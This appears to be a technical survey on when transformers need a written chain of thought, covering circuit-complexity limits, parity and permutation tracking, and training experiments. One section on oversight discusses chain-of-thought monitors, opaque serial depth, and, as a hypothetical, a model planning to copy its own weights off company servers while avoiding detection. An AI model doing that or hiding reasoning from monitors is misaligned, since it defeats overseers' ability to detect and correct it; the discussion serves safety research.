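# Expressivity versus learnability of serial algorithms in trained transformers

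## What does it mean for a model to need a written trace?

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, in 2017. It has a fixed number of layers, and one run through all of them, called a forward pass, produces one token (a word or a piece of a word). The number of layers, or depth, limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence within a pass. Models often write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, a scratchpad or a trace, before they answer. Each token of this text comes from another forward pass, so writing a trace lets a model perform more operations in sequence.

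Expressivity is about which tasks a transformer could solve exactly with some setting of its weights, and learnability is about which of those settings training reaches in practice. The two can differ even on very simple tasks, so saying that a model "needs" a trace can mean more than one thing.

### What happens in a forward pass

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the standard formal description. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. It adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on where the token stands in the text. The token *w* at position *i* therefore enters the first layer as

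x(i) = WE(w) + PE(i),

where WE is the word embedding and PE the positional encoding. Much of what follows consists of sums, which come out the same in any order, so the vectors themselves have to carry most of the information about word order.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The model computes a query, a key and a value for each position by multiplying the position's current vector by learned matrices. The score of position *j* for position *i* is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and position *i* receives the weighted sum of the values. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, and the layer adds their results to the vector already at the position.

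The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies by another matrix, adding learned constants after each multiplication.

Softmax attention, the only kind in wide use, is called "soft" because it gives every position some weight, so a head can average over the whole input. Theorists also study "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position or splits it equally among positions that tie. Hard attention that picks a single position makes the computation discrete and so easier to analyse with logic and automata theory. However, such a head can fetch only one item from the text, while a soft head can also compute what fraction of the symbols so far were 1s.

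Models that generate text mask their attention so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Within a forward pass, information can therefore travel only forward along the text and upward through the layers. If layer 20 produces a useful intermediate result at position 7, layer 21 can use it at that position or any later one, but layer 5 cannot use it anywhere, because layer 5 takes its input from layer 4. Keeping the old vectors in memory for later passes does not help, because layer 5 at position 8 still draws only on vectors from layer 4.

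Writing a token gets around this. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a token and appends it to the text. The next forward pass takes in that token at layer 1, so every layer can process the result from the top of the network, though only as much of it as one token can hold.

### Serial algorithms and the parity example

A serial algorithm is a procedure in which each step uses the result of the step before. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study a simple and broad class of such procedures, the semiautomata. A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

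q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t)).

Parity is the problem of determining whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, and it is about the smallest interesting case. The machine has two states, even and odd. A 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 1 0 1 1, starting from even, the machine passes through odd, odd, even and odd. The final state is correct because the string has three 1s.

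A recurrent neural network, an older design that carries a hidden state from one symbol to the next, can run this procedure directly. A transformer could imitate it by using one layer for each symbol's transition, but real transformers have far fewer layers than their inputs have tokens, so this works only on short strings. With a trace, the model writes each state in turn, such as "odd, odd, even, odd". To write each word, the forward pass only has to find the last state written and the next bit, then apply the rule once. Longer strings therefore need more passes but not more layers.

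Parity can also be computed without a serial algorithm, by adding up the bits and checking whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can do this, with soft attention doing the summing and the MLP taking the remainder after division by 2. On 1 0 1 1, equal attention to all four positions gives an average of 3/4, which for a four-bit string means three 1s, and the MLP has to map three to "odd". Liu and colleagues call a solution a "shortcut" if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. A shortcut in this sense still computes the exact answer.

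### Three meanings of "necessary"

In the strongest sense, a model needs a written trace for a task if no setting of its weights would let it do the task in one pass. The need then comes from the architecture, and further training cannot remove it. The standard candidate is tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements, which a transformer of fixed depth cannot do in one pass if a widely held conjecture about complexity classes is true.

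Results of this type assume a fixed number of layers, inputs that grow without end, and a network width (roughly, the size of its vectors and MLPs) that grows only moderately. The limit on width is necessary because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a network of constant depth can memorize the answer to every input of a given length if it is wide enough. That means 16 answers for strings of four bits and about a trillion for strings of forty bits. An inexpressibility result thus concerns a family of ever longer questions, and can't establish on its own that a model needs a trace for one particular short question.

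A model may also need a trace because training fails to find a solution that exists. A one-layer transformer can express parity, yet Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) report in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that the small transformers they trained on it could not fit even their training data. They take this as a sign of an optimization barrier, meaning that the search through possible weights gets stuck. Several of the theories they tested correctly predict that parity is hard, but wrongly explain this by saying that transformers can't express it. When training is the obstacle, the need for a trace depends on the training setup. Other data, another positional encoding or labels for the intermediate states might remove that need, but this has to be tested by experiment.

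Finally, people say that a model needs a trace when they have seen it fail without one. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) tested language models on 43 sets of questions without letting them write any reasoning before answering. Such a result holds for one model, one set of questions and one way of asking, and it can quickly go out of date. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 28% correctly without a trace, and its successor GPT-6 Astra answered 92%, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*. A failure also does not prove that the model is incapable of doing the task without a trace. Ward and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, partly because models trained to reason at length are not used to being forced to answer briefly.

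If no weights can do a task, training will not find weights that do, and no trained model will do it reliably on long enough inputs. But a model that fails a test might have passed with better training, and a solution may exist even if training does not find it. Even a model that gives the right parity for 1 0 1 1 may have memorized the sixteen strings of that length, or may follow a rule of thumb that fails at length twenty. Distinguishing these cases from a real solution requires testing the model on many longer strings.

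The presence of a trace is not evidence for any of the three, because models often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a propensity to think out loud and distinguish it from the necessity to do so. They consider the propensity less dependable, since a model that learned its traces were being read might override it.

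### The argument that long reasoning must pass through the trace

Korbak and colleagues argue that a written trace is necessary because of how information flows in a transformer. Hard tasks require working memory to store intermediate results for further reasoning, and only the trace carries information from later layers back to earlier ones. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the trace at some point. These are the steps the model actually performs one after another, and their number may be quite different from the number in a textbook procedure for the same task, as parity shows.

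That claim is about architecture and would hold for any weights. Korbak and colleagues add a claim about training, which is that language models tend to use the words of a trace with their ordinary meanings because they learn from human text. They call the two claims together the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its trace as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. They caution that some relevant reasoning may stay out of the trace even on a hard task, and that it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think such reasoning is likely to be necessary for acts that take planning and the avoidance of detection, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers.

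"Sufficiently long" has no numerical value in this argument. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a quantity that could be given a number, opaque serial depth. They treat an entire run of a model, including the trace, as one large circuit in which the output of each forward pass feeds the input of the next. Some points in the circuit count as interpretable, most importantly the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between such points, on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count simple operations on at most two numbers instead of layers, because there is no agreed definition of a layer. A normalization step, for instance, might or might not count as one.

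In an ordinary transformer, every written token ends an opaque path, so no such path is longer than one forward pass. A trace of a thousand tokens allows about a thousand passes' worth of serial computation, with a readable token after each pass. In a design known as latent reasoning, the model instead feeds its final vector back into the first layer without choosing a token. A thousand such passes would form a single opaque path, assuming that nobody can decode the vectors. Users of the definition must judge for themselves which points count as interpretable.

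### Why overseers want to know where the point lies

Whether a model needs a written trace matters for monitoring. A monitor is an automated system that reads the trace and flags signs of misbehaviour, so that someone can block or review the action. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. If the model could have worked out a harmful plan within one forward pass, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that it had no such plan. But if the plan required more serial steps than a pass allows, the model had to do some of the work in the text, where a monitor might catch it.

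Developers already rely on this difference. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for methods to measure which dangerous capabilities models have without a trace. Developers could then establish, as part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), that single forward passes are not enough to cause a catastrophe. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes trace monitoring as the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. He says the company can rely on it less and less, partly because models have become much smarter even when they verbalize nothing.

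A change of architecture can also move the point at which a model needs a written trace. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token, which multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of loops. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several AI safety experts feared that OpenAI's use of looping in Astra would make the technique normal, and that other companies would extend it until their models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* asks companies to track and disclose a version of opaque serial depth, the measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined. The measure appeals to overseers because they can calculate a bound on it from the design alone, before training begins, whereas testing what a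 model does without a trace requires a trained model.

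## Which serial computations can one forward pass carry out exactly?

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out any procedure with a fixed number of states in far fewer layers than the procedure has steps. In their theorems, the procedure is a semiautomaton that reads T input symbols, and the network must give the correct state after every symbol, on every possible input.

| Semiautomaton | Depth | Width and other conditions |
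|---|---|---|
| Any | Of order log T suffices | At most of order the square of the number of states |
| Solvable (no component like S5) | A depth independent of T suffices | Grows in proportion to T, and very steeply with the number of states |
| Gridworld (a walk on a line with walls) | 2 suffices | Grows in proportion to T; needs a max-pooling operation |
| Non-solvable, such as S5 | No fixed depth suffices, unless TC0 = NC1 | Holds for any width polynomial in T and precision of order log T bits |

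### Composing steps in pairs

The result for all semiautomata relies on the fact that a transformer can store how a stretch of input would change each possible state, whereas a recurrent network stores the current state. The transformer can compute these changes for many stretches in parallel, without first computing the state each stretch starts from.

Take five objects in the order ABCDE and a series of rearrangements. Five digits can describe a rearrangement by giving, for each place, the old place its new object comes from. So 21345 swaps the first two objects, and 23451 moves every object one place to the left and the first one to the end. Doing 21345 and then 23451 turns ABCDE into BACDE and then into ACDEB, which is the single rearrangement 13452. Eight rearrangements shrink to one in three rounds:

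| Round | Rearrangements, in order |
|---|---|
| Input | 21345, 23451, 13245, 12354, 23451, 21345, 54321, 13245 |
| 1 | 13452, 13254, 32451, 53421 |
| 2 | 14325, 14523 |
| 3 | 12543 |

The final order is ABEDC, and carrying out the eight rearrangements one at a time gives the same answer. The method works because composition is associative, so the rearrangements can be grouped in any way as long as their sequence stays the same. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,024 take ten rounds and a million take twenty.

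In a transformer, an attention head fetches an earlier result and the MLP combines it with the result already at the current position. The head has to put nearly all its weight on a single position, which softmax attention can do if one score is much higher than the rest. To compute the state after every symbol, not just the last, each position can fetch the result one place back in the first round, two places back in the second and four in the third. Position 8 then covers all eight inputs, and position 7 covers the first seven. The effect of a stretch of input is a list with one outcome for each starting state, so the vectors need a length on the order of the number of states, and the MLP needs a width on the order of that number squared.

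The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. If each round took two layers, an 80-layer model could do 40 rounds, enough for about a trillion steps. Limited depth alone therefore does not prevent a model from tracking five objects through any text it is likely to process.

### Parity in one layer

Computing the parity of 1,024 bits would take ten rounds with pairwise composition, but takes only one layer with averaging. At position t, a head that weights all positions so far equally returns c/t, where c is the number of 1s up to that point. For the input 1 0 1 1, the averages are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. An average of 1/2 could mean one 1 in two bits or two 1s in four, so the network also has to use the position. Multiplying each average by its position gives the counts 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the parities are odd, odd, even and odd.

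The remaining step is to take the count modulo 2, that is, to find the remainder after division by 2. An MLP can do this with a zigzag function built from the operation that sets negative numbers to zero:

f(c) = c − 2·max(0, c−1) + 2·max(0, c−2) − 2·max(0, c−3) + …

A count of three gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, meaning odd, and a count of four gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0, meaning even. Each bend in the zigzag takes one hidden unit, so the MLP needs about T units to handle counts up to T. Liu and colleagues note that the number of units would not depend on T if the MLP could use a periodic function such as sine.

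Averaging also needs precise numbers. In a string of 1,000 bits, the averages for 500 and 501 ones differ by 0.001. The number of bits per stored value has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length, to roughly ten bits for a thousand positions and twenty for a million. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, a transformer with fixed precision cannot attend uniformly to ever longer strings. It can then solve only problems in AC0, the class that constant-depth circuits can solve with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity lies outside AC0, so whether a transformer can express parity depends on the precision the theorist allows.

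### Counters, memory units and walls

Parity might look like a lucky exception, but Liu and colleagues found that solutions of constant depth are common. Their proof uses the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which does for semiautomata roughly what prime factorization does for whole numbers. It breaks a machine down into simple machines connected in a chain, where each one may use the outputs of those before it but never of those after it. For solvable semiautomata, only two kinds of simple machine are necessary, and one transformer layer can simulate either:

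- A modular counter adds up its inputs and keeps the remainder after division by some number, as in parity.
- A memory unit holds the last value written to it. An attention head can simulate it by fetching the most recent write.

A tram on a circular line with four stops, numbered 0 to 3, shows how a chain works. The inputs are "advance one stop" and "reverse direction", so the state consists of a stop and a direction. Two layers can track this state over a journey of any length. The first computes the direction at all positions at once, since it depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is odd or even. The second counts each advance as +1 or −1 according to the direction at that moment and takes the total modulo 4. If the tram starts at stop 0, the inputs advance, reverse, advance, advance, advance give 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, which is stop 2.

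The length of the chain depends on the machine and not on T, but the general bounds are very large. For a machine with |Q| states, depth can grow like |Q|^2 log |Q|, and one term in the MLP width has the form |Q|^(2^|Q|). Ignoring constants, that term is about 10^22 for five states. These bounds cover the worst machine of a given size, and the tram needs far less. "Constant depth" in the theorem means only that the depth does not grow with the input length, so the network may still be too large to build.

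Liu and colleagues found a much smaller solution for one family of machines. In their gridworld, a walker moves left or right on a line of cells, and a move into a wall has no effect. If the cells are numbered 0 to 3 and the walker starts at cell 0, four moves right and then one left take it to cell 2. Adding up the moves gives 3, because the sum includes the fourth move right, which the wall blocked.

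A transformer can solve this by finding the last time the walker stood at a wall. No wall has blocked a move since then, so adding up the later moves gives the correct position. The transformer can find this time from the running totals of the moves, which attention can compute in parallel. Suppose that on a line of four cells the total has risen by three and is now at its highest value since the rise began. The walker must then be at the right-hand wall, whatever cell the rise started from. In the example, the total climbs from 1 to 4, so the walker is at cell 3 after the fourth move, and the move left takes it to cell 2.

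This takes two layers, however long the line or the walk. It also requires max-pooling, which takes the largest of several numbers and is not part of the standard MLP. Without max-pooling, the MLP needs either width exponential in the number of cells or depth that grows with the logarithm of that number.

### Why five objects are harder than four

The constant-depth construction fails for S5, and explaining why requires two classes from circuit complexity, the study of which problems small networks of logic gates can solve. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) gives the standard definitions of both. TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. Gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs and check, for instance, whether more than half of them are 1. NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth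 may grow with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the input length.

NC1 contains all of TC0, because a small tree of two-input gates can replace a threshold gate. It is not known whether NC1 contains anything more.

Fixed-depth transformers can compute only functions in TC0 if their numbers have at most about log n bits, where n is the length of the input. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the standard proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and connects these circuits, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The circuit needs threshold gates because attention averages n numbers. Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that the bound is essentially tight, since transformers of this precision can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially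 with n.

The order of five objects is connected to NC1 through a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986. Its central idea is to build an AND gate out of rearrangements. Let p be 23451 and q be 31524, and let two bits x and y control what happens:

1. If x is 1, do p.
2. If y is 1, do q.
3. If x is 1, undo p.
4. If y is 1, undo q.

If either bit is 0, the rearrangements cancel out and the final order is still ABCDE. If both are 1, the final order is DAECB. So anyone who can track the order can tell whether x and y are both 1.

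Like p and q, the combined rearrangement is a single cycle through all five places, so one can relabel the places and use it in the next gate, and so on through the whole circuit. Each level of gates multiplies the number of rearrangements by four, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes about n² rearrangements. A method for tracking five objects can therefore evaluate any NC1 circuit.

The trick fails with four objects, because after three levels of nesting every combined rearrangement leaves all four where they were. Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements solvable if this happens after some number of levels.

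If a transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and precision of order log T could track five objects for every T, all of NC1 would therefore lie inside TC0. Liu and colleagues show that no such transformer exists if TC0 and NC1 are different.

### Is the separation still a conjecture?

As of early December 2026, whether TC0 differs from NC1 is still an open question. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August that nobody knows whether TC0 equals PTIME, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. PTIME contains NC1, so proving that TC0 differs from NC1 would have answered that question too. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) described superpolynomial lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth two as a major open problem. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would also solve that problem, because it would have to rule out polynomial-size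 circuits at every fixed depth.

A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ may look close. *TC0 wires*, a page in an online collection of open problems, records that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1+c^(−d)) wires to compute parity on n input bits, with c about 2.41. At depth three, that is about n^1.07, barely more than the length of the input. Proving a bound of the same form for one of the hardest problems in NC1, for every c above 1, would separate the two classes. The page still listed this problem as open in August.

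The date is worth checking because AI systems have recently settled several old questions about circuits. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. That result is about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication and does not settle the relation between TC0 and NC1.

An OpenAI paper published a day later contains a lower bound for general Boolean circuits, an area where research had stalled since the early 1970s, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. This is far below the superpolynomial bound that a separation requires. Duplicate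 checking cannot have a superpolynomial bound, because a shallow circuit of polynomial size can compare all pairs at once.

### More layers or blank tokens

One way around the limits of fixed depth is to let depth grow with the input length n. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that depth of order log n is enough for transformers to recognize every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. This includes the S5 task.

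Liu and colleagues had already reached logarithmic depth, but their setting allows a separately designed network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks are highly uniform, meaning that one simple rule has to define them for all lengths. This makes their result more relevant to real models, which use the same weights for short and long inputs.

They also showed that logarithmic depth is enough for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a chain of links joins two points in a network. Many questions that take several steps of inference have this form. Doubling works here too. Once the model has computed which points are at most four links apart, it can compute which are at most eight apart in one more round. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can solve either problem for inputs of every length.

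Another way to add computation is to append blank tokens, such as a row of dots, to the input. The model does not choose these tokens, so they carry no results from one forward pass to the next, but they provide extra positions at which the layers can work in parallel. This helps with tasks such as checking every group of three among a hundred numbers, since there are 161,700 groups and only a hundred positions without the blank tokens.

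*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers given a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve all problems in TC0 and no others. Blank tokens therefore cannot make the S5 task expressible at fixed depth if TC0 ≠ NC1, as is conjectured. Repeating the layers does extend the model's power. If the number of repetitions may grow as (log n)^d, where n is the input length, a padded transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, the class solvable by threshold circuits with depth of that order.

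Exact results of this kind originally held only under particular assumptions about precision, width and the type of attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that precision and depth are major factors. With constant precision, padded transformers stay within the AC classes, whose circuits have no threshold gates. They reach the corresponding TC classes when precision can grow with the input. The characterization is robust to many of the other choices, so the results about padding do not depend on one unusual definition of a transformer.

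### How power grows with the length of the trace

Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Li and colleagues, showed in 2024 that what a model gains from a written trace depends on how the trace's length grows with the input length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta bring these results together with later ones. All of these results assume a fixed number of layers and attention heads, and the ones below also allow precision of order log n bits.

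| Length of trace | Problems the transformer can solve | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Of order log n | None outside TC0 | Softmax |
| Of order n | All that take linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time | Averaging hard attention |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly PTIME | Averaging hard attention |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer program can solve | Softmax |

Averaging hard attention splits its weight among tied positions. Precision also matters when the transformer produces a trace. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer with constant-bit precision and a trace of logarithmic length stays within AC0.

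*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a short trace adds no expressive power. Suppose the input has 1,024 symbols and the trace has ten tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of two. There are then only 2^10 = 1,024 possible traces, so a circuit can contain a separate part for each one. Each part checks whether the model would have written every token of its trace, given the tokens before it. The checks can run in parallel because each part has its whole trace built in. Exactly one trace passes, and the circuit returns its answer. The resulting circuit is only two levels deeper than the circuit for a single step.

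With a trace of 1,024 tokens, the same circuit would need 2^1024 parts, so the argument no longer applies. The argument does not determine the exact length at which a trace starts to help. For S5, a trace whose length is linear in the number of rearrangements is enough, since the model can write down the order after each one.

The result for polynomial traces requires the transformer to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape, and each step depends on the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head. A transformer has no tape, so each token in the trace records one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the model adds up the recorded movements to get the head's position, then looks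 up what was written the last time the head was there. These operations fit into a fixed number of layers, so a longer computation lengthens the trace without requiring more layers.

### What the theorems leave out

All the positive results prove that suitable weights exist by constructing them directly, without using training. Liu and colleagues state that their theory covers only representability. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find it. Some related search problems are PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every case efficiently. This hardness concerns the worst case, and gradient descent did succeed on many of the machines that Liu and colleagues tried.

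A model in training also has to learn from examples which machine to imitate, whereas a proof starts with the machine's full transition table. Five states and two input symbols allow 5^10, or nearly ten million, tables. A table that differs from the right one only in a rarely used transition will agree with it on most of the data. The proofs also devote an entire network to a single task, while a language model has to fit its solution into weights used for many other tasks. The theorems don't establish how much capacity those tasks leave.

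The impossibility results apply directly to trained models, but only as input length grows without bound. The TC0 limit does not explain a model's failure to track five objects through twenty rearrangements, because composing the rearrangements in pairs would take only five rounds. The failure must come from what the model learned.

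## What do transformers learn when trained on such tasks?

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on 19 semiautomata to see whether gradient descent finds the solutions that their theorems describe. These included parity, counters up to modulo 8, gridworlds with four and nine cells, a checker for nested brackets, and several sets of rearrangements of four or five objects. The models followed GPT-2's design and had between 1 and 16 layers. Each training sequence had 100 random inputs, and the model had to give the state after each one.

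Liu and colleagues trained 20 models for each machine and depth, because the results varied a lot from run to run. They tested the models on 2,048 new sequences of the same length and kind as the training sequences, and measured the share of states that were correct. Memorizing whole sequences would not have helped, because even with only two possible inputs at each step, there are about 10^30 sequences of length 100, and no model trained on more than about five million.

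On all 19 machines, the best run got more than 99% of states right at some depth. The table gives the results for five machines, in percent, with the best run first and the median run second. A4 and A5 contain only the rearrangements that an even number of two-object swaps can produce.

| Machine | Exact solution of fixed depth? | 2 layers | 7 layers | 10 layers | 13 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
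| Parity | Yes | 99.8 / 83.0 | 100 / 84.8 | 100 / 94.5 | 100 / 90.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
| A4 | Yes | 35.4 / 30.4 | 90.9 / 60.0 | 99.1 / 74.1 | 99.7 / 88.2 | 100 / 98.5 |
| S4 | Yes | 17.6 / 15.1 | 50.8 / 36.6 | 97.1 / 71.0 | 99.9 / 91.0 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
| A5 | Not unless TC0 = NC1 | 23.1 / 18.7 | 100 / 77.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| S5 | Not unless TC0 = NC1 | 11.8 / 11.0 | 32.8 / 29.4 | 94.8 / 59.0 | 99.3 / 91.2 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

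These results don't show the theoretical divide between four and five objects. S4 and S5 both took 13 layers to pass 99%. A5 took seven and A4 took ten, even though A4 is a special case of A5. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5 may be easier to learn because its labels are more informative, with 60 possible orders instead of 12. The results are consistent with the theorems, since pairwise composition takes only seven rounds at length 100. But training may fail at a depth that is sufficient in theory, as the best seven-layer model on S5 got only a third of the states right.

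The scores also need careful interpretation, because early states depend on fewer inputs and are easier to track. A model that tracked the first half of every sequence and guessed the rest would score about 50%. Even a score of 99.3% means an average of 0.7 wrong states in a sequence of 100.

Later experiments confirm how much depth matters. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, most with four layers, on similar tasks with 8 to 128 inputs. When the models used no trace, accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed, and this happened at longer lengths in models with more layers. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4% of S5 sequences of length 40 right, although that length was within their training range. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*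 (2026) likewise reports that transformers failed to learn the class of tasks that contains S5, even at the lengths they trained on. Liu and colleagues' success on S5 therefore does not mean that an ordinary training run will succeed.

### Unstable runs and missing labels

The best of 20 runs indicates the accuracy training can reach, and the median indicates what a single run is likely to reach. For two-layer models on parity, the gap was 17 percentage points. Extra layers did not always help. On tracking three parities at once, the best five-layer model was perfect, but the best 16-layer model got 81% and the median one 48%. In some runs, accuracy rose and then fell during training. Altabaa and colleagues met a more severe form of the same difficulty, as their small transformers could not even fit their training data on parity.

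Labeling every state also makes the task much easier, because each label reveals the result of the computation so far. Liu and colleagues tested this by randomly hiding labels in S5 sequences of length 100. The transformers did worse as more labels were hidden, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed accurate throughout. An LSTM applies the same update at every position, so what it learns about a transition at one position carries over to all the others. The transformers did handle missing labels on parity.

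Labels that revealed only part of the state did less harm than missing labels. In a separate test on sequences of length 40, the best transformer still reached 99.6% accuracy when the labels gave only one element of the current S5 permutation.

### Why a parity model fails on unusual strings

All of these scores come from test sequences that resemble the training data. For a harder test, Liu and colleagues trained models on strings of 40 fair bits and tested them on strings with a different share of 1s or a different length. The transformers became less accurate as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and their accuracy dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 bits. The LSTM remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

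Liu and colleagues suspected that the transformers were counting the 1s and then converting the count to "odd" or "even", as in the one-layer construction. Such a model needs the correct answer for every count, and it can learn these answers only for counts that occur in the training data.

In strings of 100 fair bits, counts of 1s far from the average are rare. The average is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 80 has a probability of about 4 in 10 billion, so a model trained on five million such strings will almost certainly see no example that labels a count of 80 as even.

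Suppose the MLP uses the zigzag function from the previous section, and training has produced the bends for counts up to 70. Above 70, the function keeps rising, giving 1 for a count of 71, 2 for 72 and 10 for 80. If the model classifies every value above one half as "odd", it answers "odd" for every count above 70. On strings of 100 fair bits, this causes a mistake about once in 220,000 strings, so a test set of 2,048 strings would almost certainly contain none. At length 200, the typical count is 100 and nearly every string has more than 70 ones, so the model answers "odd" nearly every time and is right about half the time.

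The tests at length 40 fit this explanation quite well. When 95% of the bits are 1s, a string of 40 contains 38 of them on average, whereas a string of 40 fair bits has exactly 38 about 7 times in 10 billion. At length 128, the longest that Liu and colleagues tried, the typical count is 64, more than a 40-bit string can hold. They also sorted the test strings by number of 1s and found that accuracy fell as the count moved away from its usual value in training.

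The transformers did worse on strings with unusually few 1s than on strings with unusually many, even though every string has a low count near its beginning. A simple table of counts does not explain this result. Liu and colleagues think the models had learned to associate counts with positions, since low counts late in a string are rare in training. In support of this idea, shifting the position numbers at random during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts. It also improved accuracy on longer strings, though not to 100%. This evidence comes from the models' answers, and nobody located the count inside these networks.

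The serial algorithm avoids the problem because it never uses a count. It has two states and two inputs, so a model has only four transitions to learn, and all four occur many times in almost any training string. When Liu and colleagues had a transformer write out each state and biased its attention towards recent tokens, the transformer stayed accurate on both kinds of unusual string.

### Two senses of "shortcut"

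In much of the machine learning literature, "shortcut" means a pattern that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. The shortcuts in Liu and colleagues' theorems are shallow but exact, so it is clearer to call them "parallel shortcuts" and to use "heuristic" for a rule that is right on most training inputs without being the algorithm.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) gives an exact two-layer parallel shortcut for parity that avoids impractical assumptions, such as positional encodings that depend on string length. It also proves that one layer is not enough. The one-layer network of Liu and colleagues is not subject to this limit because it needs a wider MLP for longer strings.

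A partly learned parallel shortcut behaves like a heuristic. The imaginary network counts correctly, but its zigzag has bends only up to 70. It would be exact if the zigzag were complete. The shortcut is fragile because it relies on the count, an intermediate quantity that the original machine does not have. At length 100, the count can take 101 values, and the training data have to cover all of them.

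Many papers use "shortcut" to mean both an exact parallel solution and a heuristic at once. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) describes solving modular addition without a running state as a "shortcut heuristic" and connects it with failures on longer inputs. In models that combined attention with a recurrent network, training the attention part later prevented such shortcuts and preserved the ability to track state. But a solution can be correct without a running state. Telling an exact parallel shortcut from a heuristic requires testing the model on unusual inputs or examining how it computes its answer.

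### Two mechanisms for tracking rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined models that had learned to track three or five objects. For each task, they generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and used 90% of them for training, with every state labeled. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text.

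Researchers first worked out what different algorithms would look like inside the model. One of their methods, activation patching, uses two sequences of rearrangements that differ only in the first one. They run the model on the second sequence, but at one layer they replace the vectors at the first few positions with those from the first sequence. If the answer changes to the one for the first sequence, the inserted vectors contained the information that caused the change.

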